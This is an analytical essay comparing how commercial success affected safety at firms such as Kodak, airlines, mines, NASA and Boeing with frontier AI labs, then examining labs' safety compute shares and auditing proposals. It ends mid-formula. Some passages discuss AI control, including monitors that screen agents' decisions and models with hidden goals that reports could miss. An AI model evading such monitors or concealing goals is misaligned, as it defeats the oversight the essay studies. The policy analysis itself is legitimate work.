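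King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, checked 77 cases that Christensen and his coauthor Michael Raynor had used in their books. They asked experts on each industry whether the case had four features that the theory predicts. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the results:

| Feature | Cases with it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
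| The leading companies were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| Their products had come to exceed customers' needs | 17 |
| They were able to respond but failed to do so | 47 |
| They floundered as a result | 48 |

Only seven of the 77 cases had all four features. If the features were unrelated to one another, chance would produce four or five such cases (77 × 0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62 ≈ 4.4).

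Digitopoly describes this strict test as a very literal reading of the theory. Whether a product exceeded customers' needs matters little for whether successful companies neglect threats. The third and fourth features matter more, and their totals imply that in between 18 and 47 of the cases, a company capable of responding failed to do so and then suffered for it. However, Christensen and Raynor chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so such companies may be harder to find elsewhere.

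In the other 30 cases, the experts doubted that the companies could have responded effectively, so seeing the threat sooner might not have saved them. Post offices could hardly have beaten email, because their executives had little control over prices or labour, and timber companies threatened by plastics had no particular skill in making them.

There were 79 experts for the 77 cases, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, so most cases rest on one person's opinion and the judgements are open to question. But King and Baatartogtokh argue that a few mistakes wouldn't change the overall result. They recommend treating the theory as a warning about what can happen rather than a prediction of what most companies will do. Seagate, a disk drive maker, for example, overlooked the value of a smaller drive and temporarily lost its lead, but it usually responded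 well to such threats.

### The trouble with studying famous failures

Studying only companies that failed can suggest a cause that isn't there. Suppose 100 successful companies each receive a warning, 80 ignore it and 20 act on it, and a fifth of each group later fails. A researcher who looks only at the 20 failures will find that 16 ignored the warning, and may conclude that ignoring warnings causes failure. But the companies that acted were just as likely to fail. The researcher would have to study the 80 survivors as well to find this out, and few books cover such companies.

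A second problem is that a company has to succeed before its failure can become famous. A collection of famous failures therefore includes no unsuccessful companies for comparison, so it can't show whether success leads to neglect. Less successful camera makers, for example, may have handled digital photography even worse. Audia and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing firms with better and worse records in the same industries.

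Researchers looking back also know which warnings to look for. Digital photography replaced film, so any hesitation at Kodak now looks like a mistake. But in 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging, and it hasn't. A manufacturer that ignored this prediction looks wise, although it may have given the matter no more thought than a company that ignored a correct warning. To judge a company's foresight fairly, researchers need to know about the false alarms it received as well as the correct warnings.

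Even the famous failures are less clear-cut than the usual stories suggest. Nokia rebuilt itself as a maker of telecommunications networks during some of the same years in which it was losing the smartphone market. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) dates this radical change to 2007–2013.

### How far the cases apply to AI labs

Kodak, Polaroid and Nokia had a strong financial reason to respond to threats to their own sales, but they responded too late or without success. A lab has a weaker financial reason to prevent a serious AI failure, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Since self-interest wasn't enough to save Kodak, it seems even less likely to protect people outside a lab. Industries whose accidents can kill bystanders are a closer comparison on this point.

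But that argument assumes that labs face the same obstacles. Kodak's main difficulty was that no available business was as profitable as film, and better foresight wouldn't have created one. A lab that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model can delay the release, retrain the model or restrict who uses it, without having to find a new industry. These steps may be expensive, but the lab can take them, so in that respect it would have less excuse than Kodak for failing to act.

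Nokia's trouble with bad news is more likely to recur at AI labs. Vuori and Huy expect fear to distort reports less where people can easily observe the work, or where a false report has immediate consequences, as on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. Product safety at an AI lab is somewhat like this because customers give quick feedback, but anticipating failures is much more like Nokia's software, since an optimistic report that a model has no hidden goals could go unchallenged for years.

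Labs have some advantages over Nokia. Amodei and Hassabis are researchers, whereas Nokia's executives admitted that they didn't understand software. AI researchers also have less to fear from giving an unwelcome report, because they are scarce and can find work elsewhere, while Nokia's managers in Finland had few comparable employers to turn to. But technical skill helps an executive only if the flaw is visible. Nobody can spot a hidden goal just by using a model, so even an expert chief executive has to rely on what the safety staff report.

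Labs may also get less time to correct a mistake than Kodak did. Kodak had decades between Sasson's prototype and bankruptcy, and could revise its plans each year as film sales declined. A dangerous ability can appear in a single new model, and the lab's sales figures may not reflect it.

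## Whether profitable companies have fewer accidents

Kodak's mistakes mainly hurt Kodak, but an airline, a mine or a space agency that neglects safety can kill people. Their accident records are therefore a closer test of how commercial success might affect AI labs. Most of the studies find that companies short of money have more accidents, which supports the view that profits pay for safety. But injuries can also rise when business is booming or when a company is on track to only just beat a financial target. People who have gone a long time without an accident may also accept risks they once refused.

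### Airline profits and crashes

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, comparing their operating margins (operating profit as a share of revenue) with their accidents in the following year. The order matters because a crash costs money, so low profits in the same year could be a result of the accident rather than its cause.

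In Rose's model, an airline's expected number of accidents is its number of departures multiplied by e^(*b* × margin + other factors). The other factors include average flight length, the airline's experience and the share of its flights that go abroad. She estimated *b* at −0.969. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, would have about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

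The estimate is only 1.8 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones. This counts against the explanation that some airlines simply have better managers, who both make money and prevent crashes.

The link seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the six largest. She couldn't confirm from the accident data that size mattered, so she also looked at incidents, meaning hazardous events less serious than accidents. Airlines reported 87 incidents and about three accidents per million departures in 1981–86. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents.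 Rose couldn't tell from her data whether the richer airlines were more dangerous or more honest in their reporting.

She suggests that the largest airlines may be less sensitive to a bad year because they can raise money more easily or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, constrains them more tightly. Frontier labs can also raise money easily, but no regulator inspects them as closely as the FAA inspects large airlines.

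Later research mostly supports Rose. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, used monthly industry-wide figures for American commercial airlines from 1990 to 2014. A 10% rise in fuel prices was associated with 8–9% more accidents and serious incidents three months later, or almost one more every two months. To find out why, he examined airlines' breaches of workplace safety rules and employees' online reviews of their employers. Breaches rose with fuel prices and interest rates, and helped predict accidents. The reviews did not predict accidents, so he concluded that managers' decisions mattered more than stress among staff. But the reviews covered only 80 months, against 286 for the breaches, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of stress. The fuel-price result also depends on using a three-month delay.

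### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, came closer to an experiment than Rose, who couldn't vary an airline's profits to see what happened to its accidents. They matched American government records of injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injury rates had no relation to a company's future debt, so it is less likely that injuries caused the debt.

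Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but that link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore turned to three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unconnected with safety:

1. In 2004, a new American law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. This was a windfall for companies that had such profits.
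2. Credit markets froze in 2007, so companies with a lot of debt due in 2008 had trouble replacing it.
3. Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, which gave oil companies more money to spend at their other businesses.

In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and found that more cash was associated with fewer injuries. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's cash flow would lower its injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%.

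Each test has weaknesses. Injury rates at the companies with debts due were already on a different trend before the crisis, and the oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. An earlier study found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules, but it was small and didn't count injuries. Still, three tests based on unrelated events are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so together they are the best evidence that money itself reduces harm.

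Cohn and Wardlaw think safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. March gave similar reasons why companies neglect exploration, but in Cohn and Wardlaw's account companies make the cuts because they are short of money, so success would prevent them. Neglecting safety seems to have hurt the companies financially, since a one-standard-deviation rise in the injury rate went with a 6.1% fall in a company's market value. This may be because injured workers are less productive and other workers demand more pay for dangerous work.

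### When business is booming

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that workers in American metal mines were less safe when demand for the mines' metals was higher, so safety depended on more than money. The study combined world prices for 16 metals with quarterly records from individual mines between 1983 and 2015. World prices are a useful measure of demand here because they change for reasons unrelated to how a particular mine treats its workers.

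In their model, the number of accidents *A* depends on output *q*, on training *T*, which takes workers away from production, and on safety equipment *E*. When the price *p* of the metal rises, accidents change by

d*A*/d*p* = *A*_q · d*q*/d*p* + *A*_T · d*T*/d*q* · d*q*/d*p* + *A*_E · d*E*/d*p*

where *A*_q, *A*_T and *A*_E are the effects on accidents of a little more output, training or equipment. The output term is positive, because mining faster is more dangerous. The training term is positive too, since a mine that is busy producing trains its workers less. Only the equipment term is negative, because a mine in better financial health can more easily pay for safer machinery. The model can't show which effects are larger, so Charles and colleagues had to measure them.

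After a 1% rise in the price of the metal a mine produces, its workers' total hours rose by 0.33% in the next quarter and injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%. If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling the price would raise the injury rate by about 11%. Government inspectors also found 0.13% more safety violations for each 1% rise in price, including more that they blamed on serious negligence by the mine's operator. Severe injuries became more common, so workers weren't just reporting more minor ones. New recruits account for part of the increase, but experienced workers suffered more injuries too.

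Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of extra money from the incentive to produce more. Many mines belong to companies that also mine other metals. When the price of silver rises, a gold mine with the same owner may receive some of the extra cash, but an hour of gold production is worth no more than before. A 1% rise in the prices of the metals produced by its sister mines lowered a mine's injury rate by 0.021%, so extra money did make mines safer. But when the price of a mine's own product rose, the incentive to produce more outweighed this benefit.

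This helps reconcile the mining results with those on airlines and debt. It also shows that the profits view combines two things that come with commercial success but have opposite effects, spare money and high demand. Anthropic, with fast-growing sales and too few chips, resembles a mine whose own metal has become more expensive. Google DeepMind is more like the gold mine when its money comes from search advertising, though demand for its own models is growing too.

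The comparison with mining is weaker for safety work that takes little from production. Miners have to stop digging to attend training, but a lab can hire someone to design tests without giving up many sales.

### Just reaching the target

Companies may also neglect safety when they are close to missing profit forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found higher injury rates at companies that met or just beat stock analysts' forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injury rates were roughly 12% higher at these companies than at all others, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). The sample had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings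 Pressure* (2017).

A manager who expects to fall just short of an earnings forecast can close the gap by making people work harder or by cutting costs that investors are unlikely to notice, such as training and supervision. Caskey and Ozel found signs of both. The study doesn't prove that the forecasts caused the injuries, but the link was weaker where managers had other reasons to pay attention to safety: in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a bad safety record could put at risk.

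Peter Madsen, who studies risk-taking in organisations, examined 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, his university, accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were very close to its target. The likelihood of an accident was 7% lower for each 10% that profits were above or below the target. Madsen thinks earlier studies disagreed because researchers looked for a straight-line relationship between profit and safety, which couldn't have shown a peak in the middle.

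Madsen's finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the poorest airlines are the most dangerous. But his targets reflect each airline's own recent performance, so an airline that loses money every year can still be on target. Rose's results concern how much money an airline makes, while Madsen's concern whether it is doing as well as usual. In their theory of aspiration levels, Cyert and March expected managers to search for alternatives after missing a target. Madsen's results suggest that managers who can still reach a target may also take risks to do so.

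Lenders can create similar pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened after companies broke the conditions of their loans, which gives lenders more say over how a company is run. It attributes this to cost-cutting that lenders demanded. By contrast, *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more stock analysts follow, and managers at those companies were more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. Analysts may improve safety by asking how a company met its targets, though they may also harm it by setting targets the company can barely reach.

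### How NASA came to accept warning signs

Workplace injuries are common enough for a careful manager to see whether precautions are working. Catastrophes are much rarer, and the space shuttle is a better guide to how people behave when they have only a short record to learn from. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. NASA had kept flying shuttles even though seals had come back damaged from earlier flights.

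The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA had treated the success of earlier flights as evidence of safety. He thought the erosion of the seals should have been a warning, because the designers had never expected it. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident could hardly show which estimate was right, since even at the engineers' estimate the chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% (0.99²⁴). NASA had declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*.

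In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe a process they call fine-tuning. Engineers and managers pursue partly conflicting goals and try to learn from experience. Each success makes them more confident, so they keep adjusting the system in ways that lower its chance of success, until something breaks.

A hypothetical flight programme shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose the first flight has a 0.5% chance of disaster, and after each safe flight the managers save a little money or time, which multiplies that chance by 1.1. By the 25th flight the chance of disaster is 4.9%, nearly ten times what it was. The programme still has a 61% chance of completing all 25 flights safely, compared with 88% if nobody had changed anything. Most such programmes would therefore finish with a perfect record, and their managers would see it as proof that the savings had been harmless.

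NASA had learned a similar lesson from the Apollo programme, whose analysts predicted that many astronauts would die. The forecasts could have damaged the programme, and NASA stopped making them. After the Moon landings succeeded, the analysts looked far too pessimistic, although Apollo may have done better than they predicted because its engineers had worked so hard to reduce the risks. This is close to what the crowding-out view predicts, since success discredited the people who had been looking for ways the programme could fail.

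The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people gradually treat an abnormal event as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it. NASA stopped flights to repair obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it didn't make time to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand. Something similar could happen at an AI lab that fixes every fault its customers report but never investigates odd behaviour that has so far been harmless.

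NASA had no profits, though, and too little money for its ambitions. It also needed to keep to its launch schedule to secure funding from Congress each year. The lack of money, the schedule pressure and past success all encouraged NASA to take risks, so the shuttle accidents can't show how much success contributed.

### Learning from near misses and failures

Experiments can isolate the effect of a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data about failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices because the danger felt smaller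 to them.

Near misses can be reassuring or alarming, depending on what people record. Suppose a seal has a 10% chance of having a flawed design. A sound seal erodes on 2% of flights and never fails. A flawed one erodes on 30% of flights, and one in ten of those flights ends in disaster. If a flight returns safely with an eroded seal, someone who records only the safe return should lower their estimate of a flaw slightly, from 10% to 9.7%. Someone who also records the erosion should raise it to 60%. The same applies when a lab's staff catch a model attempting something dangerous just in time.

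Organisations may learn more from real failures. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Madsen and Vinit Desai, concludes that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that the knowledge they gained from failures lasted longer. This supports the crowding-out view, because an organisation that rarely fails would learn less and forget it sooner. It also suggests that a catastrophe too severe to be allowed to happen even once would be harder to prevent, because organisations couldn't learn from an earlier one.

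However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on how researchers usually reach such conclusions. It applied the standard method to simulated data in which nobody learned anything, and still got strong results in favour of learning. For example, this can happen when many organisations each launch two rockets and every launch has a 50% chance of success. Half of those that failed the first time succeed the second time, so on average they improve, while half of those that succeeded the first time then fail, so on average they get worse. Organisations seem to learn from failure even though all the results are luck. With improved methods, the same study found no direct evidence that liver transplant centres learned from failure. The launch result is therefore weaker support for the crowding-out view than it first appears.

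### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing had the money that NASA lacked. Its revenue passed $100 billion for the first time in 2018, the year a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

In its final report on the crashes, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that competition with Airbus, whose A320neo was selling very well, had put Boeing's staff under great pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule. Boeing also wanted pilots to be able to switch to the new plane without simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to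 respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing kept assuming that pilots would react within four seconds.

The committee also described a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who checked safety on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate.

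Lack of money can't explain Boeing's 737 MAX crashes. The company spent more than $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, and the eventual fix made MCAS compare readings from two sensors, both already on the plane. Fear of losing money didn't prevent the crashes either, although they cost Boeing some $20 billion and American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. Boeing's managers would have had to recognise the danger before the prospect of such losses could lead them to protect the company, as defenders of profit argue it does when a company is valuable and has more to lose.

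Boeing was rich and in a close race with Airbus, and the committee's account fits the rivalry view best of the three compared earlier. Boeing had also built 737s since the 1960s, and that experience may have made its staff too confident that another version would be safe. But Airbus had no comparable crashes, so rivalry doesn't make such failures inevitable.

### Which of these companies a frontier lab resembles

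Investors have given Anthropic and OpenAI plenty to spend, so neither looks much like the indebted companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study. That could change, especially for OpenAI, which relies on investors to cover its losses. If that funding stopped, the evidence from airlines and workplaces suggests that safety would suffer before the company failed.

A mine during a price boom is a better match for a fast-growing lab. The lab's staff are also in a similar position to NASA's managers before Challenger, because they release one model after another without a catastrophe and have to decide what that record proves. Caskey and Ozel's results apply most directly to Anthropic, which now has public shareholders, though any lab that has promised investors a certain revenue can fall just short.

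Most of the statistical studies measure how well companies keep up precautions they already understand, such as maintaining aircraft or training miners. For an AI lab, such precautions are closer to product safety than to the search for unknown failures. A rich lab could therefore do better than a poor one at preventing familiar faults, as Rose's results would suggest, without being any better at anticipating new ones.

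Researchers also have far less data on AI labs. Rose had 726 yearly records from individual airlines, averaging 1.3 accidents each, and American law made it hard to hide a crash. Five frontier labs would take 145 years to produce as many records. No lab has yet caused a catastrophe, so researchers comparing labs will have to rely on near misses, many of which become public only if the lab chooses to disclose them. They would face the same difficulty Rose had with the largest airlines, because a lab that reports more near misses may be more dangerous or just more honest.

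## How much the labs say they spend on safety

On the crowding-out view, safety's share of a lab's resources should shrink as the lab succeeds. Yearly figures from each lab would be the obvious way to check, but neither of the two best-known figures shows a trend. OpenAI promised in 2023 to set aside a fifth of its computing power, and then disagreed with its critics about what it had promised. Anthropic measured its own safety share, but only for one week in July 2026. The two figures are also hard to compare because they count different work as a share of different totals.

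### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it would give the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was a clear case of safety foresight, because no such system existed. Less than a year later, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

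Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, according to six anonymous people familiar with its work. The team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers revised every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget meetings. It published some research, including an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back more ambitious work. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Leike, writing under his own name, said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

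Nobody has given Kahn a measured share. One of his sources mentioned "1% or 2%", but only to show how loosely people could read OpenAI's promise. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The source said OpenAI never told the team which it meant.

The words "secured to date" matter even more, because they fix the total at its July 2023 level. A group of US senators missed this in 2024, when they asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the company had secured roughly as much by July 2023 as it was using at the end of that year, a fifth of that amount would be 1.2% of the total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used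 5% a year, the share would be 0.3%. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while the share of its computing power that went to this work fell by more than 90%.

OpenAI told the senators that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still honouring it. The original announcement partly supports this, since it called Superalignment the company's main research bet but expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement reserved the computing power for the problem of aligning superintelligence, and the letter to the senators spoke of "AI safety", which is much broader. Stopping today's chatbot from giving harmful answers would count under the second description and not under the first. A promise to pay for foresight had become one that OpenAI could keep by paying for product safety. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still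 say that it has time left. (OpenAI's separate 20% figure for the overhead of monitoring measures something else.)

It is harder to establish why the team was short of chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman and the staff forced the board to take Altman back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. This explanation has more to do with office politics than with success or rivalry. The sixth source said the shortage had been there from the beginning, and if so, politics can't be the whole explanation. Under both the crowding-out view and the rivalry view, a team with nothing to sell would do badly in a quarterly budget. Telling the two views apart would require knowing what OpenAI did with the chips it refused the team.

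Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike with a different approach to safety, which was to concentrate on testing models under development, with "a very tight feedback loop", and rely less on theories about making future models safe. James March's account of exploration predicts that managers will prefer work that gives quick results. Their preference may also have been a reasonable scientific judgement, since a theory about a system nobody has built can easily fail to apply to the systems that are eventually built.

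### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public follow how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. Anthropic examined the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 and estimated that about 6% went to safety research, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported.

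Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12%, which news reports interpret in two ways. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes it as the share of AI-driven research devoted to safety, which would mean that AI-driven research focuses more on safety than research overall does. EconoTimes describes it as the share of research computing power that AI-driven research uses for any purpose. The second reading seems more likely because Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might reserve some computing power for safety and limit how much AI research agents can use. The 6% and the 12% would then be the current levels of those two quantities. On that reading, AI-driven research used about twice as much computing power as safety research did, though some projects could belong to both.

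Anthropic calls the 6% a conservative estimate because it excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the computing power used to run its safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous use. The company adds that the share understates its effort because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. This is plausible for research that mostly involves reading what a model wrote, but less convincing for experiments that involve training large models. The Superalignment team evidently planned work that needed a lot of chips.

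A single week is also a poor guide to a year. Suppose a lab uses 6 units of computing power on safety research every week. Its research as a whole might use 100 units in a week when it is training a large model and 50 in a quiet week. Safety's share would then rise from 6% to 12% with no increase in safety research. Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next model until January, so a higher safety share for December would be little evidence that safety research had grown unless the company also published the amounts.

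The 6% is probably a large sum of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. If research used two thirds of that quarter's total and the July week was typical, safety research got about $400 million in three months. Even if research used only a third, safety research got about $200 million, or $800 million at a yearly rate, which is nearly twice what Anthropic spent on computing for all purposes in 2023.

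The amount of computing power Anthropic uses for safety research has almost certainly grown, as people who think commercial growth funds safety would expect, but safety's share of research computing power could have risen or fallen. If the share was 20% in 2023, it has fallen by more than two thirds, and if it was 2%, it has tripled. Such a fall would be consistent with the view that commercial work crowds out safety research, while a tripling would count against it.

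### How one lab can have four safety shares

Some of these problems would go away if every lab kept the same kind of accounts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how that might work. Their aim is to let outsiders verify that a lab has slowed down its work on more powerful models, so they care most about catching hidden capability research, but the same records would show how much goes to safety. Their method has four steps:

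1. The lab logs every job its chips run, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long, and what code, data or model it used.
2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. It then separates research that improves capabilities from everything else and estimates how much computing power sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 projects that it has classed as something other than capability research. A random draw picks the projects, and those that used more computing power are likelier to come up.
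4. An outside auditor checks the result.

To show what a lab might publish, Dean and Larsen give an example in which capability research takes 64% of all computing power and serving customers takes 19%. A further 2% serves customers in conversations that the lab later uses for training. Research with little effect on capabilities takes 4%, classifiers that watch for misuse take another 4%, and 7% is idle. These percentages are illustrations and don't describe any real lab. They are still useful for seeing how much depends on the choice of total:

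| What the lab calls its safety share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research, out of all computing power | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Non-capability research, out of all research | 4 ÷ 68 | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers, out of all computing power | 8 ÷ 100 | 8% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers, out of research and classifiers | 8 ÷ 72 | 11.1% |

A lab could truthfully publish any of the four figures. Even the lowest may be too high, because research that doesn't improve capabilities isn't necessarily about safety and could instead be about product design.

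The hardest decision is how to classify research that serves both safety and capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, begin with the simplest rule, counting everything an AI company does as capability work. This rule would be almost impossible to cheat, but a lab under a limit could not put its remaining chips into safety. So they exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, and possibly more, while treating doubtful cases as capability work. They would rather misclassify a harmless project than let a lab pass off capability research as something else. They also pay little attention to activities that use little computing power, since these hardly affect the total.

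These rules make sense for slowing AI down, but they would be a poor measure of how hard a lab looks for failures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Anthropic has long defended as safety research, would almost certainly count as capability work. So would a method that made models more honest if it also made them more useful. If a lab's research uses 100 units of computing power, of which 6 serve only safety, 14 serve both aims and 80 serve only capability, its safety share is 6% under the strict rule and 20% under a generous one. Anthropic used something close to the strict rule in July, although it had good reason to want a higher number. If another lab published a figure of 15% next year using a more generous rule, it might still be doing less safety research than Anthropic.

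Auditing would not remove the problem. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to withstand a company that wants to cheat, for example by running research on chips outside the accounts or mislabeling capability projects. With stronger checks, they expect to keep the error to about 6% even when a company tries hard to evade the rules. That would be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research. But if they mean 6% of all computing power, the error could be larger than the 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example.

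They also want labs to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties. Labs could first include them in the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53, and later move them to their financial reports. A chief executive who signs the figures would have a reason to check that they are true. At present, labs that publish a safety share do so voluntarily and in whatever form they like.

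For some labs, even the total is unclear. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab share chips with their parents' other businesses. xAI's parent, SpaceX, rents capacity to Anthropic, and those chips could be counted in xAI's total or only in Anthropic's. A low safety share at one of these labs could come from counting chips that its researchers never use.

Counting people avoids these questions, but headcount is also an imperfect measure of safety effort. The Superalignment team had about 25 people but too few chips, so its headcount would have overstated OpenAI's effort. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 technical employees to projects that included alignment was a clearer sign of changed priorities than a press statement, but it's hard to say how many of them work on failures nobody has seen yet. Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. IT之家 reported that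 by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. A lab could keep a tenth of its researchers on safety while its AI agents worked almost entirely on capabilities.

Published papers are even weaker evidence of safety spending. The Superalignment team published a well-known paper in December 2023, while it was failing to get the chips it requested. A lab may also withhold its most alarming results, or publish a lot of safety research because doing so helps it recruit.

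Oversight is another kind of safety work that a research share can miss. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 records a week for closer examination, and people look at about 50 of them. The computing power needed to check agents' decisions grows with the use of agents, whether or not anyone at the company is studying new dangers. A lab with many customers and agents could therefore spend heavily on oversight while spending very little on anticipating failures.

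### Reserving computing power for safety

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a way to enforce a minimum amount of safety research even if nobody can agree on what counts. Auditors would check whether a lab had published all the code and results from the computing power reserved for that research, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety. A lab that used the reserve to build better models would be giving its methods away to competitors.

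This rule is clever, but it would push labs towards safety research that they can safely publish. A lab that has found a way to get round its own model's safeguards, or is testing whether a model can help make a virus, has good reason to keep that work secret. Much of the most valuable work on anticipating failure might therefore fall under the rule's exceptions, where auditors would still have to use their judgement.

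Under a proposal from IFP, a think tank, governments would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Once a lab passed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers and building applications, or to making further automation safer. A lab could satisfy this proposal by selling more, without doing any more safety research. That would please its shareholders and slow down the most dangerous work, but it would not help anyone find out what might go wrong.

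### How much would be enough

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. It's hard to say whether a third is too much or too little without some idea of how much a given amount of research reduces the danger. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, specifies this relationship in the model in which catastrophe risk fell from 75% to 51%. The results depend heavily on the inputs, but the model shows what anyone who proposes a figure has to assume.

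At full speed, the lab in the model gives customers 45% of its computing power, capability research 50% and safety research 5%. The model covers 18 months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, explains that this period begins when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. The lab's computing power doubles every six months throughout, so a constant 5% share gives safety research a growing amount of computing power.

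The danger at any moment, as a rate per month, is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

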